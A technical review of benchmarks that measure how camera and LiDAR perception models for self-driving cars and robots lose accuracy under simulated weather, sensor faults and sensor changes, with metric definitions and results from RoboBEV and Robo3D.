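# Robustness of robot perception models under domain shift, sensor failure and platform change: benchmarks and what they reveal

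## How perception models work, what shifts them, and how robustness is scored

A robot perception model is a neural network that takes in raw sensor data, mostly camera images and laser scans, and returns a description of the surroundings that the machine can act on, such as where other cars are, where the road runs and how far away a wall is. Self-driving cars, drones and legged robots all depend on such models. Engineers train them on recorded, hand-labelled data and usually test them on more data from the same collection, where the best models do well. The same models lose anywhere from a little to nearly all of their accuracy in fog, when a camera fails, when a sensor is in a new position or when they run on a different kind of machine. Researchers call any such difference between the training data and the data in use a domain shift. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy under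 such a shift, and since about 2019 researchers have built a family of public test sets, or benchmarks, to measure it.

### Sensors and tasks

A camera produces a grid of coloured pixels several times a second. A LiDAR fires laser pulses and times their echoes to measure distance. Each echo gives one 3D point, and a full scan, called a sweep, gives a point cloud, often with tens of thousands of points. Images capture edges, colour and light, which help a model tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, but they don't measure distance directly, so the model has to infer it. Point clouds locate surfaces to within centimetres, but they are sparse and have no colour.

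Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) compared a LiDAR detector, PointPillars, with a camera detector, MonoDIS, in *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the driving dataset of the same name. Overall the two found objects about equally well, but the LiDAR model led on cars by 68.4 to 47.8 points of average precision, while the camera model led on bicycles by 24.5 to 1.1. The bicycle gap arose partly because a bicycle is thin and returns few laser points, and partly because the training of MonoDIS gave extra weight to rare classes. Many carmakers favour camera-only systems because cameras are cheaper. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, put a camera at $100 to $1,000 and a LiDAR at $10,000 to $100,000.

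The most common task is 3D object detection. For each object, such as a car, pedestrian or traffic cone, the model outputs a box with a class, position, size and heading, and on some datasets a speed. Map segmentation labels each cell of a top-down map, for example as road or vehicle. Occupancy prediction divides the space around the robot into small cubes and predicts which ones contain something, and what. This helps with objects that don't fit a standard box, such as an overhanging branch. Depth estimation gives a distance for every pixel of an image.

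Many recent driving models do this work in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down map of features around the vehicle. LiDAR points already have 3D coordinates, so a network can sort them into small cubes or vertical columns and process the resulting grid. Camera images have to be converted, and *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do it. Some models predict a depth for each pixel to place the image features on the map. Depth-free models start from candidate objects in 3D space, compute where each would appear in the images, and collect the features there. An error in predicted depth can put a correctly recognised car in the wrong place, which is one reason to expect the two designs to react differently to bad images. Fusion models combine camera and LiDAR features, often on a single BEV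 map.

A single snapshot contains little information about speed, so many models also use data from the preceding moments. When Caesar and colleagues gave PointPillars ten merged LiDAR sweeps, covering half a second, instead of one, its average speed error fell from 1.21 to 0.30 metres per second and it found more objects. But a fault half a second ago can then still affect the current output.

### The nuScenes dataset

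Several of the main robustness benchmarks are altered copies of nuScenes. To build nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues drove two Renault Zoe electric cars through Boston and Singapore and selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, favouring busy junctions, construction sites, jaywalkers and rare objects. Each car carried six cameras with a combined 360-degree view, five radars, and one 32-beam LiDAR that turned 20 times a second and had a range of up to 70 metres. Annotators labelled two moments per second, about 40,000 in all, and drew 1.4 million boxes in 23 classes, ten of which are used in the detection task. The usual split is 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing.

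About 19% of the labelled frames in nuScenes show rain and 12% were taken at night, so a model's "clean score", its score on the original test data, is a score on undamaged data that can include rain and darkness. The route planners did not aim for snow or fog. Both cars had the same sensors in the same positions, so nuScenes alone cannot show what happens when a sensor moves.

### Four kinds of change

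A sensor can keep working but deliver degraded data, as when fog washes out a camera image or a rough road blurs it. Researchers call a defined degradation of this kind a corruption, and they usually simulate it and grade it by severity.

A lost sensor delivers only part of its normal output or none at all, as when a cable works loose and the left-hand camera goes black. Many benchmarks list this among the corruptions, but it differs from a corruption like fog, which still leaves some trace of a pedestrian in the image. With a black image, the model has to rely on the other cameras, the LiDAR or earlier frames.

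Moving a sensor can change what a perception model receives even when the sensor works perfectly. If a company develops its detector on a saloon car and then fits the same LiDAR to the higher roof of a delivery van, the laser beams strike a pedestrian at different angles and heights, and the points form a pattern that was rare or absent in training. The van's engineers can at least give the software the LiDAR's new coordinates, whereas after a small accidental shift the software keeps using the old ones. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, point out that bumps in the road can shake sensors out of alignment, and that the team behind one large dataset had to recalibrate almost every day.

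The last kind of change is a move to a different platform, such as when a detector trained on data collected by cars runs on a four-legged robot. The robot carries its LiDAR at knee height and pitches with every step. Viewpoint, motion, the pattern of laser points and the surroundings all change together.

These kinds of change overlap, since a new platform nearly always means a moved sensor, but they are tested separately. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 contest with one track that included corrupted images, another for LiDAR placement and another for transfer between vehicles, drones and quadrupeds. Work centred on cars tends to leave out platform change. The review by Song and colleagues lists environmental variability, sensor noise and misalignment as the major factors in robustness, but not a change of platform.

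Deliberate attack is a separate subject. An attacker computes a small change to the input, tailored to a particular network, that makes it fail; nobody designs fog that way. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference formally. Take a classifier f, an input x with correct label y, and a set C of corruptions. Corruption robustness is an average:

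average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness is a minimum, over every perturbation δ smaller than some budget b:

minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

A model can have a high average score but a very low minimum. Some methods, such as *RESBev* (2026), an add-on for BEV models, aim to improve both, but they still treat natural corruptions and attacks as distinct threats.

### The corruption recipe

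The standard way to test models on degraded data comes from that same paper by Hendrycks and Dietterich. They built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test whether a classifier can name the object shown. They applied 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, which gives 75 versions in all. The correct labels stay the same, so researchers can run an already trained model on the clean and corrupted images and compare the errors.

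Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they did. In earlier experiments, networks trained on one type of blur had not become good at handling other types, so a good score from a network trained on the benchmark's fog may show only that it can handle that particular fog. For tuning, they supplied four extra corruptions, one per group, including a spatter of rain or mud on the lens.

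*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) soon applied the same 15 corruptions and five severities to object detection, including detection in street scenes, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) still tests detectors on common corruptions of this type. Synthetic corruptions are useful for controlled comparison because every corrupted frame has a clean version with the same street, cars and labels, so any difference in score comes from the corruption. Real bad-weather recordings have no such matching clean frames. As Dong and colleagues note, they tend to be small and to come from other cities, vehicles and sensors, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the weather from the effect of the city.

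Whether or not simulated fog resembles real fog, someone has to choose how thick to make it. The first version of *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023), a camera benchmark, set its three severity levels to avoid performance drops too large to support reliable conclusions. That is sensible, but it makes the size of the average loss partly a design decision, so the ranking of models is safer to rely on than the loss itself. Some corruptions also remove the evidence altogether. RoboBEV's hardest camera fault blacks out five of the six cameras but still counts the objects in front of them when scoring, so even an excellent model could not match its clean score.

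### Scoring detection: mAP and NDS

All the robustness measures rest on an ordinary accuracy score. For detection the usual one is mean average precision (mAP). Take one class, say pedestrians, and sort the model's detections by confidence. Going down the list, keep track of precision (the share of detections so far that are right) and recall (the share of real pedestrians found so far). Average precision, AP, is in essence the area under the curve that plots one against the other. On nuScenes a detection is right if its centre lies close enough to the true centre on the ground plane, and the score averages over a set D of four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and over the set C of classes:

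mAP = 1 / (|C| × |D|) × Σ AP(c, d), summed over all classes c and distance limits d

Older benchmarks such as KITTI required the predicted box to overlap the true one. A pedestrian's box is so narrow that a small position error leaves no overlap, so camera models, which often misjudge distance, get no credit for those detections. The choice of rule can change how models rank. In the comparison by Caesar and colleagues, switching to centre distance put the camera model MonoDIS ahead of both LiDAR models on bicycles.

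mAP ignores how good a matched box is beyond its rough position. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds five average errors, which the benchmark computes only on matched detections: position, size, heading, speed and attributes (whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing, for instance).

NDS = 1/10 × [ 5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error)) ], summed over the five errors

Half the score thus reflects whether the model found the objects, and half how well it described them. For example, PointPillars and MonoDIS had nearly the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%, but PointPillars had an NDS of 45.3% and MonoDIS 38.4%. MonoDIS misjudged speed by 1.55 metres per second on average, and any error above 1 metre per second earns zero for the speed term.

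Because NDS is constructed this way, it can fall proportionally much less than mAP when conditions worsen. If PointPillars lost half its mAP in fog but its remaining detections were as precise as before, its NDS would fall only from 45.3% to about 37.6%, a relative loss of 17%.

Benchmarks usually score segmentation and occupancy by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, or by its mean over classes (mIoU). They score depth by the average error as a fraction of the true distance, where lower is better.

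### Scoring robustness: mCE, mRR and relative corruption error

Raw scores under corruption are hard to average, because some corruptions are harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with this by dividing a model's error by that of a fixed reference model, the early network AlexNet, under the same corruption. The mean of these ratios is the mean corruption error (mCE). Xie and colleagues adapted it to detection, with 1 − NDS as the error and a camera model called DETR3D as the reference. For corruption i, with sums over the severity levels:

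CE(i) = Σ (1 − NDS of the model) / Σ (1 − NDS of the reference)

mCE = the mean of CE(i) over all corruptions

Expressed as a percentage, the reference model's mCE is exactly 100, and lower is better. The numbers depend on both the choice of reference and the underlying score. *Robo3D* (2023) computes mCE for LiDAR models from mIoU or a heading-weighted form of mAP instead of NDS, so an mCE of 95 there does not mean the same thing as a 95 on RoboBEV.

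A model can get a low mCE by being more accurate overall, even if corruption raises its error a great deal. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw this in their first results. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7. But its relative mCE, which compares only the increase in error from clean to corrupted images, was 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's, so most of the apparent progress in robustness was progress in overall accuracy.

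The mean resilience rate (mRR) takes accuracy out by comparing each model with itself:

RR(i) = average NDS over the severities of corruption i / clean NDS

mRR = the mean of RR(i) over all corruptions

A higher mRR is better, and 100% would mean no loss. This measure can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model with a low clean score has little to lose. Three models from the first RoboBEV results show both problems. The column for NDS under corruption is the clean NDS multiplied by the mRR.

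| Model | Clean NDS | Average NDS under corruption | mCE (lower is better) | mRR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (the reference) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 100.0 | 70.8% |
| BEVFormer (base) | 0.52 | 0.31 | 98.0 | 60.4% |
| BEVFormer-S (small) | 0.26 | 0.20 | 114.4 | 76.9% |

BEVFormer-S (small), which uses no earlier frames, has the highest mRR of all the models that Xie and colleagues tested, but it is too inaccurate to use in a car. Its score on clean data is lower than the scores of BEVFormer (base) and DETR3D on corrupted data. BEVFormer (base) beats DETR3D, the reference model, on mCE, but its NDS falls by 0.20 under corruption while DETR3D's falls by 0.12, which nearly eliminates its large lead. mCE and mRR are of little use unless they are read together and alongside the clean score.

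Both are also unweighted averages. The formal definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but the benchmarks count every type equally, and a large drop in performance under one type may not show in the mean.

Dong and colleagues report the loss instead of the remainder. Their relative corruption error is

RCE = (clean score − average score under corruption) / clean score

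which is one minus the resilience rate, provided that both use the same score and the same corruptions. In their tests BEVFormer's mAP fell from 41.7% to 22.8%, an RCE of 45%. Their average covers only the corruptions that apply to a given model's sensors, so a camera-only model and a LiDAR-only model face different lists, and the authors warn against comparing the overall scores directly.

Some of these metrics have similar names but different definitions. Relative corruption error divides by the model's own clean score, while the relative mCE of Hendrycks and Dietterich divides by AlexNet's drop in accuracy. Song and colleagues describe a LiDAR benchmark whose "mCE" is the average drop in accuracy, with no reference model.

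### Two test sets called nuScenes-C

The most confusing name is nuScenes-C, which two teams independently gave to versions of the nuScenes validation set that they had corrupted in different ways.

| | nuScenes-C of Xie and colleagues (RoboBEV) | nuScenes-C of Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors affected | Cameras | Cameras and LiDAR |
| Corruption types | 8 | 27 |
| Severity levels | 3 | 5 |
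| Found only here | Darkness, reduced colour depth, dropped cameras | LiDAR crosstalk, distorted objects, misaligned sensors |
| Main score | NDS | mAP, with NDS as a second score |
| Robustness measures | mCE and mRR | Relative corruption error |

Even corruptions with the same name differ. DETR3D keeps 45% of its clean NDS under RoboBEV's snow, but only 15% of its clean mAP under the snow of Dong and colleagues, where mAP falls from 34.7% to 5.1%. Both the snow and the metric differ, and these figures don't separate their effects. New papers still use the name "nuScenes-C" without specifying which suite they mean. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses it for the 27-corruption suite, which a reader can tell only from the number of corruptions or the citation.

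## Camera-only detection under simulated faults: RoboBEV

RoboBEV measures how much accuracy camera-based driving models lose when their images get worse. Xie and colleagues took the 6,019 labelled moments in the nuScenes validation set, each with six camera images, and applied eight corruptions to every image at three severities, producing 866,736 corrupted images. They ran 30 camera-only models on them: 26 versions of 3D detectors, and four models for map segmentation, depth and occupancy. Most were tested as their developers had released them. Two detectors needed retraining first because their released versions started from a network that had already been trained on the validation images.

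| Corruption | Settings (easy, moderate, hard) | Average share of clean NDS kept | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Adds 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5 to the brightness value | 79% | 54–96% |
| Fog | Three steps of thicker, rougher fog | 77% | 55–93% |
| Colour quantisation | Fewer bits per colour at each step | 69% | 56–80% |
| Camera crash | 2, 4 or 5 of the six cameras stay off | 66% | 53–71% |
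| Motion blur | Blur radius of 15, 15 or 20, with growing spread | 59% | 46–71% |
| Frame lost | Each camera drops each frame with probability 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6 | 57% | 48–65% |
| Dark | Scales brightness to 50%, 40% or 30% | 45% | 12–66% |
| Snow | Blends blurred flakes into the image, in three strengths | 35% | 14–59% |

The last two columns cover the 22 detectors for which Xie and colleagues list results by corruption. How much a corruption changes the pixels overall is a poor predictor of how much it lowers the detection score. Brightness changes lower the score the least, even though they shift pixel values a great deal. Motion blur lowers it by about 40% while barely altering the distribution of pixel values.

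A model with memory may be able to use a camera's previous image when the fault is "frame lost", because each camera drops out independently at every moment. At the hardest setting, though, the previous image is also missing five times out of six. In a camera crash, the same cameras stay off from frame to frame, so the model has no previous image from them to use.

The 66% for camera crashes overstates how well detection holds up. The crash setting removes an average of 3.7 of the six cameras, and DETR3D, the benchmark's reference model, keeps only 33% of its mAP, slightly less than the share of cameras still working. NDS falls less because half of it is computed only on the objects the model finds.

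### A clean lead that disappears

Detectors that score higher on clean data mostly also score higher on damaged data, but their lead can disappear. The clearest example is the lead of Sparse4D, which has the highest clean score in the benchmark, over DETR3D. The averages in this table come from the full results that Xie and colleagues published for each corruption.

| | DETR3D | Sparse4D |
|---|---|---|
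| Clean NDS | 0.4224 | 0.5438 |
| mRR (share of clean NDS kept) | 70.77% | 55.04% |
| Average NDS under corruption | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| Clean mAP | 0.347 | 0.441 |
| Average mAP under corruption | 0.177 | 0.190 |
| Speed error on clean images (m/s) | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Speed error on brightened images (m/s) | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Speed estimates explain much of this result. DETR3D uses images from a single moment, so it estimates objects' speed badly with or without corruption. Sparse4D also uses three earlier frames, and its better speed estimates account for nearly half of its 0.121 NDS lead on clean data. Even brightening, the mildest corruption, wipes out the advantage in speed estimation. The rest of the lead comes mainly from finding more objects, where Sparse4D stays slightly ahead under corruption.

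The two detectors therefore perform about equally in bad conditions, despite Sparse4D's low mRR. Its better score on clean images gives it little advantage in snow or darkness. Other models with memory also misjudge speed more on damaged images, but not always by this much. The speed error of SOLOFusion, which uses up to 16 earlier frames, rises only from 0.24 to 0.38 metres per second on brightened images. Xie and colleagues don't isolate the cause of this difference.

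### The worst cases

Some detectors fail almost completely. BEVerse (swin-t) has a respectable clean NDS of 0.4665 but keeps 12.71% of that score in the dark, where its mAP is 0.02. BEVDet (r50) keeps 16.58% of its score in snow. The labels in brackets name the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the images. "r50" and "r101" are 50- and 101-layer versions of the older ResNet design, "vov" is VoVNet, and "swin-t" is a small Swin Transformer.

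The backbone seems to matter especially in darkness. BEVDet keeps 29% of its score in the dark with ResNet-50 but 12% with a small Swin Transformer, at the same image size and with a slightly higher clean score. VoVNet versions of two other detectors do better than their ResNet versions in snow and much worse under motion blur. This second comparison isolates the effect of the backbone less well, because the VoVNet backbones also had extra training in depth estimation on another dataset.

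Models for the other tasks also perform worse, but with only one or two models tested per task, the figures are examples more than rankings. The overlap score of CVT, a map segmentation model, falls from 0.348 to 0.170 when frames are lost and to 0.177 in snow. The average error of the depth model SurroundDepth grows from 28% of the true distance to nearly 50% with lost frames and to 42% in snow. The score of the occupancy model TPVFormer falls from 0.521 to 0.193 in snow, but only to 0.490 when images are brightened.

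### Turning images into a top-down map

Xie and colleagues attribute part of these differences to the way a model gets from flat images to positions on the ground. A pixel fixes a direction from the camera but not a distance. If the camera sits at position c and the pixel looks along direction r, the object is somewhere on the line

position = c + d × r

where d is the unknown distance.

Depth-based models, including BEVDet, BEVDepth, BEVerse and SOLOFusion, estimate d directly:

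1. An image network computes features for each small patch of the image.
2. A second branch of the network predicts how far away each patch is.
3. The model uses that distance and the known position of the camera to place the features in 3D space.
4. It collects the features into the cells of a top-down grid and looks for objects there.

Query-based models work in the other direction. DETR3D, for example, goes through these steps:

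1. It starts with a fixed set of object queries, each of which stands for a possible object and carries a guessed 3D position.
2. It computes where that position would appear in each camera image.
3. It reads the image features at those points.
4. It uses them to correct the guess, repeats the process several times, and outputs a box.

BEVFormer follows a similar process for the cells of a map instead of single objects. PETR skips the projection in step 2 and attaches 3D position information to the image features, so queries can search them directly.

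If a pedestrian stands 20 metres away and a depth-based model estimates 23, the model places the features three metres too far out along the same line of sight. Under the nuScenes rules, the detection counts as correct only at the loosest distance limit, 4 metres. At the other three limits, it counts as both a false alarm and a missed pedestrian.

Query-based models don't estimate depth explicitly, but they still have to work out where along a line of sight an object lies, because every point on that line appears at the same pixel. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RayD3D* that one pixel in BEVFormer can feed several map locations, which also leads to misplaced objects.

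### Does avoiding depth estimates help?

Xie and colleagues conclude that depth-free models are more robust. They compared BEVDepth's depth predictions on clean and corrupted images and found the largest changes in snow and darkness, where its detection score also falls furthest. This is consistent with depth errors causing the drop in score but doesn't prove it, since snow and darkness are also among the hardest conditions for most depth-free models.

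The snow results are the best evidence that depth-free detectors are more robust than depth-based ones. In the table of results by corruption, all twelve depth-free detectors keep at least 35% of their score in snow, while none of the ten depth-based detectors keeps more than 31%.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two groups also differ in many other ways. Of the 14 depth-free versions in the benchmark, 13 started from a network already trained on a related task, compared with only one of the 12 depth-based versions. The depth-free models also mostly use larger images, typically 1600 × 900 pixels rather than 704 × 256. The fairest comparison is between PETR (r50) and BEVDet (r50), which have similar clean scores, similar backbones and no such pre-training. PETR keeps 61% of its clean score and BEVDet 52%, but PETR's images have four times as many pixels, and only BEVDet's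 training rebalanced the rare classes.

Ding and colleagues later tested BEVDet and BEVFormer with the same ResNet-50 backbone. BEVFormer again did much better in snow, keeping 33.5% of its performance compared with 16.3% for BEVDet, but the two were about level in the dark, at 27.9% and 29.2%. BEVDepth4D, a depth-based model that also uses one earlier frame, kept 41.8% in the dark. Depth-free projection therefore seems to help in snow, but its advantage in other conditions is doubtful.

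*Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (2026) also found mixed results when it switched off cameras on a car with two ordinary front cameras and fisheye cameras at the sides. PETR had the highest mAP in every case, and kept 61.1% of its usual score with both front cameras off. But when only the front-left camera was off, the depth-based BEVDet lost 3.7%, less than PETR or BEVFormer. All three lost about half their usual score when the left side camera was off.

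### Pre-training

Pre-training means starting from a network that has already learned another task. In RoboBEV, that network is usually FCOS3D, which detects objects from one camera at a time. Pre-trained models do better as a group, but the pre-trained and depth-free groups contain nearly the same models. To separate the two effects, Xie and colleagues trained BEVDet (r101) with and without pre-training.

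Pre-training makes BEVDet more robust to some corruptions and less robust to others. The share of its score that it keeps rises from 66% to 80% under colour quantisation, from 58% to 69% under motion blur and from 29% to 37% in the dark. The share falls from 64% to 55% in fog, and falls slightly for both camera faults. Its average NDS over all eight corruptions rises from 0.206 to 0.213, a gain of 3%.

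Pre-training designed to handle missing images helps more with camera faults. M-BEV hides parts of the camera input during pre-training, so the network has to learn to work without them. It raised PETR's NDS from 0.235 to 0.276 under camera crashes and from 0.234 to 0.272 with lost frames.

### Longer history

SOLOFusion has three versions, which use a short stretch of past images, a long stretch, or both.

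| SOLOFusion version | Clean NDS | mCE (lower is better) | mRR | NDS with lost frames | NDS in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.391 | 108.68 | 61.45% | 0.220 | 0.203 |
| Long | 0.485 | 97.99 | 64.42% | 0.249 | 0.281 |
| Combined | 0.538 | 92.86 | 64.53% | 0.346 | 0.263 |

The combined version has the lowest mCE of all 26 detectors. But it keeps almost the same share of its clean score under the faults as the long version does, so its lower mCE mostly reflects better clean accuracy. It is also the only one of the three trained with rare classes rebalanced, and it scores lower than the long version in the dark. Its large gain when frames are lost is the strongest sign that the combination itself helps.

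Two other detectors can be compared with and without memory of earlier frames, and the results conflict. BEVerse (swin-s) keeps 50% of its clean score under corruption with memory and 30% without, though the version without memory is a weak baseline, with a clean NDS of only 0.27. BEVFormer (base) keeps 60% with memory and 69% without. Memory still raises its average score under corruption from 0.286 to 0.313, but this is only a quarter of the gain on clean data.

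Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the two models store information from earlier frames. BEVerse uses a fixed number of recent frames, while BEVFormer carries one map forward and keeps updating it, so errors can build up. When they measured BEVFormer's internal features over a run of damaged frames, the error grew with time but stayed lower than without memory. A camera that stays off is harder to handle than one that drops frames at random. In their example images, BEVFormer still predicted objects in the missing view when frames had dropped out at random, but output nothing there when the camera had stayed off.

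### The CLIP backbone and training on the corruptions

Xie and colleagues also tried to build a more robust detector by replacing BEVDet's backbone with that of CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match a huge collection of internet images with their captions. CLIP recognises objects unusually well in unfamiliar kinds of images, and they wanted to see whether this would carry over to 3D detection.

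They tried three ways of training it, each with and without the eight corruptions in the training data:

| BEVDet version | Clean NDS | mRR, clean training | mRR, trained on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original backbone | 0.350 | 58.5% | 82.1% |
| CLIP, backbone frozen | 0.222 | 52.6% | 71.7% |
| CLIP, everything trained at once | 0.361 | 59.1% | 80.8% |
| CLIP, detection head first, then everything | 0.371 | 61.2% | 84.3% |

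The clean NDS scores are for the versions trained on clean data. A frozen CLIP backbone does badly, because captions teach a network little about where things are in space. Training the whole model at once gains almost nothing, probably because the untrained detection head disturbs the backbone's features early in training. The two-stage recipe works best, but with clean training data it adds only 2.7 points of mRR over the original backbone, while training on the corruptions adds more than 20.

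Xie and colleagues want RoboBEV results to come from models that were not trained on the benchmark's corruptions, since such training prepares a model for the test. It can also teach a network to ignore snowflakes, but it hardly helps with camera faults because it cannot restore a missing view. When BEVFormer's training includes the corruptions, its NDS in snow doubles from 0.186 to 0.381, while its NDS under camera crashes rises only from 0.315 to 0.327.

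In these training experiments, PETRv2, a version of PETR that also uses earlier frames, keeps 86% of its clean score without any training on corruptions. This is far more than any detector in the main comparison keeps, and Xie and colleagues do not explain why. The score could be this high because the earlier frames were left uncorrupted, so the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Other large image networks may also help. *Robust Bird's Eye View Segmentation by Adapting DINOv2* (2024) applies DINOv2, a network Meta trained on unlabeled images, to map segmentation, and trains only a small set of added weights. It reports that the resulting model is more robust to various corruptions than the fully trained SimpleBEV.

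### Newer camera-only results

The designs in RoboBEV date from 2021 to 2023, and clean scores have risen considerably since. *RoPETR* (2025) reached an NDS of 0.614 on the nuScenes validation set, compared with 0.544 for Sparse4D. It scored 0.709 on the test set. These results are for clean images, and Sparse4D's case suggests that RoPETR's lead might not hold on damaged ones.

Ding and colleagues tested on RoboBEV using models trained only on clean data. Their method addresses the depth problem directly by training the camera model to make its top-down map resemble that of a LiDAR detector, which serves as the teacher. Plain copying would also pass on information a camera can't use, such as the density of laser points, so the method concentrates on the line of sight. It pulls the camera features at an object's true distance towards the LiDAR features there, and pushes apart those at nearby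 wrong distances. It also gives more weight to lines of sight where the two maps disagree. Once trained, the model needs only cameras and runs as fast as before.

| Model | Clean NDS, before → after | mRR, before → after | Average NDS under corruption, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.374 → 0.419 | 52.2% → 54.7% | 0.195 → 0.229 |
| BEVFormer | 0.354 → 0.414 | 62.1% → 64.8% | 0.220 → 0.268 |
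| BEVDepth4D (r50) | 0.484 → 0.507 | 61.1% → 64.6% | 0.296 → 0.328 |
| BEVDepth4D (r101) | 0.535 → 0.553 | 55.9% → 58.4% | 0.299 → 0.323 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and they are largest in snow, where BEVFormer keeps 42.0% of its score, up from 33.5%. The method helps BEVFormer even though that model makes no explicit depth estimate, which suggests that distance is a weak point of both designs. The last two rows show the same pattern as Sparse4D and DETR3D. A larger backbone and larger images give BEVDepth4D a clear lead on clean data and practically none under corruption. None of these models reaches the 0.347 that the combined SOLOFusion averaged under corruption in 2023, although SOLOFusion uses far more past images.

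*RESBev* achieves much larger gains by predicting the current top-down map from the previous one and the car's own motion, then using the damaged images to correct the prediction. This add-on raises BEVFormer's NDS from 0.302 to 0.509 in snow and from 0.298 to 0.512 under camera crashes, close to its clean score, but slows it by about a tenth. The add-on's training included fog, brightness and lost frames but not snow or camera crashes, so the gains carry over to unfamiliar faults.

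These numbers aren't directly comparable with RoboBEV's, because the severity settings differ and "frame lost" here means that another camera's image replaces the missing one. With up to four of six cameras black, most of the recovered detail must also come from earlier frames, so the results depend heavily on whether those frames were damaged too. In a separate segmentation test on a simpler model, with 50 damaged frames in a row, the overlap score in fog fell only from 28.4% to 27.9%.

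*Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) also uses its own corruption set, which damages all six cameras at once, so its results can't be compared directly with RoboBEV's.

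## LiDAR-only perception under weather and hardware faults: Robo3D

*Robo3D* tests the robustness of LiDAR models, as RoboBEV does for camera models. A LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness does not impair it, but fog, dust, dark paint and other cars' lasers all change the echoes it receives. *Robo3D* simulates eight problems of this kind on the validation sets of four driving datasets, one at a time and at three severities, producing about 476,000 altered point clouds. Three of the datasets, KITTI, SemanticKITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, come from 64-beam LiDARs, and the fourth, nuScenes, comes from a 32-beam one. The altered version of nuScenes is called "nuScenes-C", a name already used by two other test sets.

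Robo3D tests 34 models and variants on 3D object detection and LiDAR segmentation. In segmentation, a model gives every point a class, such as road, car or person. The reference models for mCE are CenterPoint for detection and the smaller version of MinkUNet for segmentation.

### What each corruption does to a point cloud

Fog droplets weaken a laser pulse on its way out and again on its way back. For an object at distance R, the simulation reduces the intensity i of the echo to

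i × e^(−2αR)

where α describes how strongly the fog weakens light. The droplets also reflect some of the pulse themselves. If their echo is stronger than the object's, the real point disappears and a false point in the fog replaces it.

On a wet road, water reflects much of the pulse away from the sensor. The simulation weakens the echoes from the ground and deletes any that fall below the sensor's noise level, so the scan loses points on the road but not on cars and people. For snow, the simulation scatters flakes around the car and calculates which beams they block and how much light they reflect.

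A LiDAR on a shaking or turning car records different parts of one sweep from different positions, which skews the point cloud. Robo3D crudely imitates this "motion blur" by adding random offsets to the coordinates. Dust and insects on the sensor's cover can block whole beams, so the missing-beam test deletes all the points from randomly chosen beams. Crosstalk happens when a LiDAR picks up pulses from another LiDAR and calculates false distances. Robo3D simulates this by moving a small share of the points far from their true positions.

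Dark paint absorbs near-infrared light, so a black car may return almost no echo. The "incomplete echo" test removes most of the points on vehicles and bicycles but keeps the labelled boxes, so a detector may have to find a car from a twentieth of its points. The cross-sensor test imitates a LiDAR with fewer beams by deleting some beams and then half of the remaining points.

| Corruption | What changes | SemanticKITTI (light, moderate, heavy) | nuScenes, if different |
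|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Back-scattering coefficient | 0.008, 0.05, 0.2 | |
| Wet ground | Water depth | 0.2, 1.0, 1.2 mm | |
| Snow | Snowfall rate | 0.5, 1.0, 2.5 | |
| Motion blur | Standard deviation of the offsets | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 m | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 m |
| Missing beams | Beams left | 48, 32, 16 of 64 | 24, 16, 8 of 32 |
| Crosstalk | Share of points moved | 0.6%, 0.8%, 1% | 3%, 7%, 12% |
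| Incomplete echo | Share of vehicle points deleted | 75%, 85%, 95% | |
| Cross-sensor | Beams left, before halving the points | 48, 32, 16 of 64 | 24, 16, 12 of 32 |

The beam numbers in *Robo3D* probably refer to the beams that remain. The appendix describes them as beams dropped, but that would make the light setting the harshest.

### Which corruptions cost most

The next table gives the average share of the clean score that models keep, calculated from the team's results for each model.

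| Corruption | Segmentation, SemanticKITTI (22 models) | Segmentation, nuScenes (12) | Detection, KITTI (7) | Detection, nuScenes (5) | Detection, Waymo (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 72% | 81% | 76% | 77% | 64% |
| Wet ground | 88% | 97% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Snow | 80% | 71% | 71% | 68% | 93% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 79% | 72% | 86% | 69% |
| Missing beams | 88% | 84% | 78% | 74% | 85% |
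| Crosstalk | 71% | 56% | 96% | 80% | 92% |
| Incomplete echo | 87% | 80% | 86% | 71% | 89% |
| Cross-sensor | 69% | 57% | 67% | 51% | 69% |

The change to a sparser sensor is the worst or second-worst corruption in every column. At the heavy setting, only about an eighth of the points from a 64-beam LiDAR remain. Missing beams harm performance much less. The 64-beam datasets lose the same number of beams in both tests, so the extra halving of points in the sparser-sensor test probably causes much of the difference. Wet ground hardly affects detectors because the deleted points belong to the road.

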